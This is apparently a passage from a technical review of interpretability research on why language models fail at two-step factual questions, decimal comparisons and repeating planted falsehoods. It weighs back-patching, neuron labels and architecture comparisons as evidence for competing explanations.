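To find the bridge entity, Biran and colleagues used Patchscopes, which copies a vector into a second prompt designed to make the model describe it. If the model wrote about John Lennon, they counted the vector as containing him. At the last token of the first-step description, here "Imagine", this worked in 41 to 78% of cases, mostly in early layers. The final answer usually appeared in later layers, at the end of the prompt. They concluded that early layers take the first step and later layers the second. If the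 first step finishes too late, the remaining layers may not hold the fact that the second step needs.

They tested this with back-patching:

1. Run the question and record the vector at one position after a late layer.
2. Run the same question again and insert that vector at the same position after an earlier layer.
3. Let the model continue, so that the vector passes through the layers in between a second time.
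4. Repeat this for other pairs of layers, and count the error as corrected if any pair gives the right answer.

| Model | Corrected at the end of the first-step description | Corrected at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 41.0% | 42.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 32.4% | 36.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38.8% | 47.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 57.3% | 57.8% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 66.3% | 56.4% |
| Pythia 12B | 63.2% | 61.8% |

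The counting rule in step 4 is generous because one successful pair is enough for an error to count as corrected. A model with 32 layers has 496 pairs. If each had an independent 0.1% chance of producing the right answer by luck, 39% of errors would count as corrected. Luck probably accounts for much less than that, because the pairs aren't independent and a random disturbance seldom produces the right name. The successful pairs also cluster in particular layers. A fair estimate would still require choosing one pair on some questions and testing it on others. Under the same rule, back-patching preserved 100% of the answers that were already right, but this only means that at least one pair left each answer correct.

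Biran and colleagues use back-patching as evidence for their explanation that the bridge entity appears too late, not as a practical repair, since nobody can tell in advance which pair of layers will work. Their other measurements support this explanation less well. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge entity first appears at layer 8.9 on average when the answer is right and at layer 11.9 when it is wrong. In Llama 2 7B, the gap is 0.2 layers. In Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, the bridge entity appears slightly earlier in the failures, yet Pythia 6.9B has the highest correction rate in the table. Averages may hide late cases, but lateness can hardly be the whole explanation in that model.

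### Other explanations of the same repair

A vector from a later layer may differ from the original in several ways, such as representing the bridge entity more strongly or already containing part of the final answer. Back-patching introduces all these differences at once, so other researchers have accepted the result but explained it differently.

Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *CaKE*, divided the failures in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct into two groups. In one, the model takes the same second step correctly when a different first step leads to the same bridge entity. In the other, it fails however the question reaches that entity. The table shows what Patchscopes found at the end of the prompt, with Llama before the slash and Qwen after it:

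| Questions | Bridge entity found | Average first layer | Final answer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered correctly | 68 / 53% | 13.2 / 7.9 | 57 / 71% |
| Wrong, but right with another first step | 60 / 64% | 9.8 / 9.5 | 23 / 39% |
| Wrong with every first step | 18 / 19% | 21.1 / 13.5 | 18 / 25% |

In the middle row, the bridge entity is present about as often as in correct answers, and in Llama it appears earlier. Yao and colleagues suggest that its signal is too weak to trigger the second step. In the last row, the entity rarely reaches the end of the prompt, and when it does, it arrives late. Back-patching worked better for the failures in the middle row, while copying the vector from the first-step description to the end of the prompt usually worked better for those in the last row.

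The split is persuasive evidence that two-step errors don't all have the same cause. The evidence that a weak signal is one of the causes is weaker, because back-patching gives the model extra layers as well as a possibly stronger signal. Amplifying the bridge entity at its original layer would test the effect of signal strength without adding layers.

The place where the second step reads the bridge entity is also uncertain. When Yao and colleagues replaced the entity at the end of the prompt, the answer changed to match in 85% of cases in Llama and 97% in Qwen. When Zahedi and colleagues made a similar replacement in Gemma, it worked in at most 8%. The models may differ, or one of the edits may have changed more or less than the bridge entity.

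Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, question whether models take the steps in order. They studied GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on questions with two to four steps. Among the questions that Llama answered correctly and for which Patchscopes found both the first bridge entity and the final answer, the answer appeared in an earlier layer than the bridge entity in 37% of two-step, 46% of three-step and 70% of four-step questions. They propose that early layers recall many associated facts at once, sometimes including the answer, and that attention in later layers picks out the relevant one. On this view, errors arise because early layers recall too little about the later steps or because late attention extracts too little of what they recalled, and back-patching helps by putting the missing facts into the early layers.

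This fits the data, but Liu and colleagues reinterpret back-patching without running a new experiment on it. Their evidence about errors is a correlation, with Patchscopes finding the later entities less often in wrong answers. The reversed order is also weakest for the two-step questions that started the dispute. On average, the answer comes before the first bridge entity only in Llama's four-step questions, by 1.4 layers, and one of their filters against accidental matches reduces that gap to 0.2 layers.

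In *Back Attention* (2025), Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou emphasise competition between answers. They gave Llama 2 7B prompts such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is", where the correct answer is Leopold. The model answered 52.3% of 568 prompts about people correctly. In 42.4% it named the bridge entity, which in the Mozart example is his mother Maria. In the remaining 5.3% it skipped the first step, which in the same example means naming Mozart's own spouse. Gemma also named the bridge entity when it answered "Florida" instead of "Tallahassee".

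Tokens can't receive information from later ones, so the vectors at "mother" are identical whether the prompt is about Mozart's mother or her spouse. The late-layer vectors there already favour "Maria". Yu and colleagues found that wrong answers naming the bridge entity drew more heavily on these late-layer vectors than right answers did. When this information reaches the end of the prompt around layer 28 of 32, the last few layers add some support for "Leopold" but more for "Maria".

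Part of this contrast follows from how Yu and colleagues chose the cases. A run that ends in "Maria" will naturally show more influence from the place that favours "Maria". The word order of the prompts matters too. In "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the model can begin to combine the steps at "Imagine" because it has already read "spouse". It can't do that at "mother" in the Mozart prompts. The cause that Yu and colleagues found may therefore matter mostly for prompts with their word order.

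### Putting the right entity in place

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) comes closer to testing timing separately. Shi took the model's own vector for the bridge entity from a neutral sentence, "This is about [name]", and inserted it at the end of the first-step description. Each insertion used the vector from the matching layer, so the entity was equally clean at every layer and only the depth changed.

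Inserting a clear representation of the right entity in the early-to-middle layers (2 to 10 in Qwen2.5-7B, 6 to 12 in Qwen3-8B) raised accuracy from 3–6% to 20–26%. Later insertions failed, so a clear representation doesn't help if it arrives too late, as Biran and colleagues' explanation requires. But this doesn't show that the representation arrived late in the original failures, because one that was weak or missing in the early layers could have had the same effect. Naming the entity in the question raised accuracy only to 22–34%, so most of these questions failed for a reason that identifying the entity better wouldn't fix.

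Shi mainly studies a failure observed after a known training step, in which models fine-tuned on a changed fact, such as a person's new citizenship, stated the new fact but often failed questions that built on it. At layer 24 of Qwen2.5-7B, the vector representing the person's country was closer to the new country than to the old one in only 38% of questions, compared with 23% before the training. Replacing that vector with the model's own vector for the new entity raised accuracy from 21–28% to 35–55% across three models, while using the vector for the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20%.

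Shi attributes the failure to fine-tuning, which rewards the model for writing the new word but not for representing the new entity in its middle layers. Adding a training term that rewards this representation raised accuracy on such questions from 30% to between 62 and 71%. Supporting this explanation took both the location of the failure and a training change that the explanation predicted would help.

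Researchers can learn more about the cause of an error when they control all of a model's training. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on invented facts. It learned every fact individually, but its training combined only some of them into two-step questions. Afterwards, it could answer new combinations if the second fact had appeared in two-step training questions and failed if it hadn't, regardless of whether the first fact had.

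The lower layers formed the right bridge entity either way. The researchers suspected that the upper layers had never learned to take the second step, because for a single fact the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only have to pass it on. To check this, they continued training only the upper layers on the single facts that had failed as second steps, presented as internal vectors instead of words. Two-step accuracy on those facts improved substantially, although this training contained no two-step questions.

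In this small model, the error can be both located and explained. Training never required the upper layers to use those facts. Large models may fail for the same reason, but their training data are too vast and varied to establish it in this way.

### What would decide between the explanations

The explanations make different predictions about interventions that nobody has yet compared on one set of failures:

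| Explanation | Change that should correct the error | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The first step finishes too late | Supply the bridge entity earlier, at its original strength | The entity was already there in time |
| The signal is too weak | Amplify the bridge entity at the layer where it already is | Only moving it to an earlier layer helps |
| The bridge entity doesn't reach the end of the prompt | Copy it there, at the same layer | It was already there and in use |
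| Early layers recall too little about later steps | Strengthen early traces of the final answer | The traces are as strong as in right answers |
| The bridge entity outcompetes the answer | Remove its late, direct push on the output | The right answer doesn't take its place |
| Later layers can't take the second step | Train those layers to take it | An early, clear bridge entity is enough |

A fair comparison would use the same models and word order throughout. Researchers would choose the layers and strengths using a separate set of questions, and insert unrelated entities as a control. The fourth row needs particular care, because strengthening traces of the answer comes close to supplying it. The tests may well show that different explanations fit different groups of failures, as Yao and colleagues' division already suggests.

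### Bible verses and decimal numbers

Labels on neurons can make the location of an error seem to explain its cause. In 2024, the research organisation Transluce used its Monitor interface to study why Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct ranks 9.8 below 9.11. Some of the neurons that contributed to the error had descriptions that referred to Bible verses, and removing them raised accuracy by 21 percentage points. An appealing explanation is that the model may be treating decimals as verses, since 9:11 comes after 9:8 in chapter-and-verse numbering.

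The descriptions come from a model that Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned to describe every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, they report that its descriptions match a human expert's in quality on automated metrics. But Joshi and colleagues point out that a good description of this kind predicts when a neuron will be active on new text, which is a correlation and doesn't establish what the neuron contributes to an answer. They add that such descriptions can score well even for random structure.

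Transluce's removal of the neurons is evidence that they affect the output. The Bible explanation is a further claim about what they compute. A neuron that is active on verse references might respond to any pair of numbers joined by punctuation, or to any numbering in which 11 follows 8, such as software versions and section headings. Bible verses would then be only the most common example in the texts used to describe the neuron.

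Several tests could tell these possibilities apart. One uses the numbers 160.8 and 160.11, which can't be verses because no book of the Bible has more than 150 chapters. If the same neurons cause the same error there, "Bible verses" is too narrow a description. Another test sets the neurons to the values they take in a biblical passage, which should also produce the error in a run that would otherwise be right.

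The gain in accuracy also needs checking, because removing the neurons might just make the model prefer the number with fewer digits, which is the right answer for 9.8 and 9.11. Asking the model which of 9.8 and 9.85 is larger would reveal this, because 9.85 is larger both as a decimal and as a verse number.

The Bible-neuron explanation must also account for Sandoval's finding that the same model gets this comparison right when the prompt has a plainer layout. If these neurons explain the error, they should be less active, or have less influence, in the plain layout. Sandoval's repair, which copied attention outputs at layer 10, might work by changing the input to these neurons or through a separate mechanism. Recording the neurons during the repair would be a simple way to find out.

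### Replacing attention and keeping the data

Some explanations attribute errors to a type of component instead of a particular one. A common explanation of hallucination is that attention retrieves whatever is available in the context, whether or not it is true. In *From Architecture to Output*, Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) tested this by comparing Pythia models, which use attention, with Mamba models of similar size. Mamba carries information forward in a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every earlier token. Both families were trained on the same data and split text into the same tokens.

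The researchers planted a false statement, for example that Sydney is the capital of Australia, among true ones, and then asked about it. They used 111 facts and varied the length of the text and the position of the false statement, for 666 trials per model:

| Size of the pair (Pythia / Mamba) | Pythia repeated the falsehood | Mamba repeated the falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| 410M / 370M | 97% | 64% |
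| 1B / 790M | 98% | 81% |
| 1.4B / 1.4B | 97% | 28% |
| 2.8B / 2.8B | 98% | 85% |

The conclusions exclude the smallest pair of models because it often couldn't use the planted text at all. In the other four pairs, the difference remained among facts that both models could answer correctly without planted text. The larger Mamba models could also usually repeat a planted *true* statement about something they couldn't otherwise answer, so the difference wasn't simply a failure to process the text.

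The models showed no such difference when answering from memory. The two largest each got 3 of 200 obscure factual questions right. Sadi and colleagues take this as a sign that attention isn't responsible for failures of recall, but scores this close to zero would make any difference hard to detect.

The comparison supports a link between architecture and repeating falsehoods. The researchers acknowledge that the families also differ in other parts of their design and in training settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of attention. In the table, Mamba's rate rises from 28% to 85% between the two largest sizes, while the gap between the families at the largest size is only 13 points. Something other than the absence of attention therefore has a large effect on how often a Mamba model repeats falsehoods.

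A second experiment by Sadi and colleagues shows how a successful correction can suggest the wrong cause. Language models often build further false claims on an early mistake, and one explanation is that they have the correct information but stay consistent with what they have already written. The researchers took 111 such answers from three models, replaced the first wrong fact with the right one and let the model continue. The share with later errors fell from 92.5% to 48.1%.

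Replacing the early mistake with a different wrong fact worked about as well as replacing it with the right one. The wrong fact left 60.8% of answers free of later errors, compared with 54.6% for the right fact. When asked directly, the models gave the right answer in only 2 of the 111 cases. The early mistake did influence what followed, but the models had hardly any suppressed knowledge that correcting it could free. Activation patching could use the same control. If activations from another wrong answer correct the error as often as those from a right one, the repair doesn't depend on restoring correct information.

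### Using a location without an explanation

A location can still be useful before anyone has explained it. Earlier work on two-step questions found where the bridge entity appears, so researchers can now debate whether it appears too late or too weakly, and they know which layers and positions to change to find out. Without the location, they could say little more than that the model can't combine facts.

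An incomplete explanation can also lead to a useful repair. Yu and colleagues concluded that some information became available in layers too late for the model to use it properly, so they added a small attention mechanism that lets an early layer read from later ones. After they trained it, Llama 3's accuracy on two-step questions rose from 11.5% to 47.8%, and three other models improved by 31 to 34 points. In the example they inspected, the mechanism read mainly from the late layers at "mother", as intended. Training on the task probably accounts for some of the gain, and the result is compatible with most of the rival explanations, since many of them also predict that access to later information would help.

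According to Joshi and colleagues, Nanda and others make a more general version of this argument, that researchers should judge interpretability work by whether it succeeds on well-chosen practical tasks, without requiring a full account of the mechanism. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is informative about other situations only if it rules out explanations that would fail there. They cite edits that stop working when someone rewords the question, and probes that fail on new kinds of data.

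How much explanation a repair needs therefore depends on where people will use it. If the inputs will resemble those in the test, a measured improvement with little damage elsewhere is a good reason to adopt it. Removing the Bible neurons to improve decimal comparisons is harder to justify, because they may also help the model put software versions in order, and the label "Bible verses" gives no reason to check for that.
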